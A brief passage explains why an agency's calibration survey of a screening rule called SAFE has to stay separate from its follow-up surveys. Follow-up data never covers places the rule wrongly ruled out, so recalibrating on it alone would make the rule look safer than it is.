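The agency should keep that calibration survey separate from SAFE's follow-up surveys. The follow-up teams never visit places the procedure has already ruled out, including the poor ones it ruled out by mistake. If the agency recalibrated using only the follow-up data, it would miss those mistakes and could conclude that the rule was safer than it is.
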